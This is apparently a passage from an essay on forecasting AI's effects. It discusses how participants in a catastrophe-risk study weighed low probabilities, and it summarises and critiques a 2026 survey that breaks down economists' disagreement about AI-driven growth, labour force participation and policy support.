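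The experiment did not measure moral values. Participants estimated how likely a catastrophe was, but not how bad it would be compared with other harms or how much money they would spend to prevent it. Some of their comments suggest that people who give low estimates may still take the risk seriously. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. People with such views might well support safety research while thinking its advocates greatly exaggerate the danger.

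### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, separates forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its effects, though it covers the American economy rather than extinction. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy funded this study too.

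Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists' average probabilities were 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth around 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

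Karger and colleagues then used a variance decomposition to divide the variation in the economists' growth forecasts into four parts. This works because the total variance of a set of forecasts equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. They applied the rule to scenarios and to forecasters.

| Source of variation in forecasts of growth in 2030 | Share |
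|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy will grow in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4%, and nearly all of that concerns the effects of AI at a given level of ability. Disagreement about effects accounts for a larger share of the variation, 39.7%, in forecasts of the proportion of adults in the labour force in 2050, while disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.2%.

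In a 2025 review of growth forecasts, Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagreed mainly about future AI abilities. Both conclusions could be right about different people. Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, and both expect growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.5% if it does not. Their forecasts differ by only 0.3 percentage points. If both expected 15% growth from rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by five points. Differing expectations about AI progress explain little of the economists' disagreement because few of them expect even very capable AI to transform the economy. Among people who do expect that, timelines could matter a great deal.

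The method may also overstate how much of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about effects. That error is probably small, since the median growth forecasts for those scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. The rapid scenario poses a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines something far more capable, and the method would again count their disagreement as one about economic effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its influence was limited, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

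Many of the economists' disagreements about AI's effects concern how quickly businesses will adopt it and how long productivity will then take to rise. Cotra could reasonably count these as disagreements about takeoff speed. Other disagreements, such as how many new jobs will replace the old ones, are harder to describe as questions of timing.

The study also comes closer than the adversarial collaboration to measuring values, because it recorded which policies people supported. Only 13.7% of economists favoured a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, although the two groups' median forecasts for growth around 2030 were 2.5% and 2.4%. The economists even expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. Different views of how fast AI will advance explain very little of their opposition, which may reflect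 different values, or costs that growth and employment forecasts omit.
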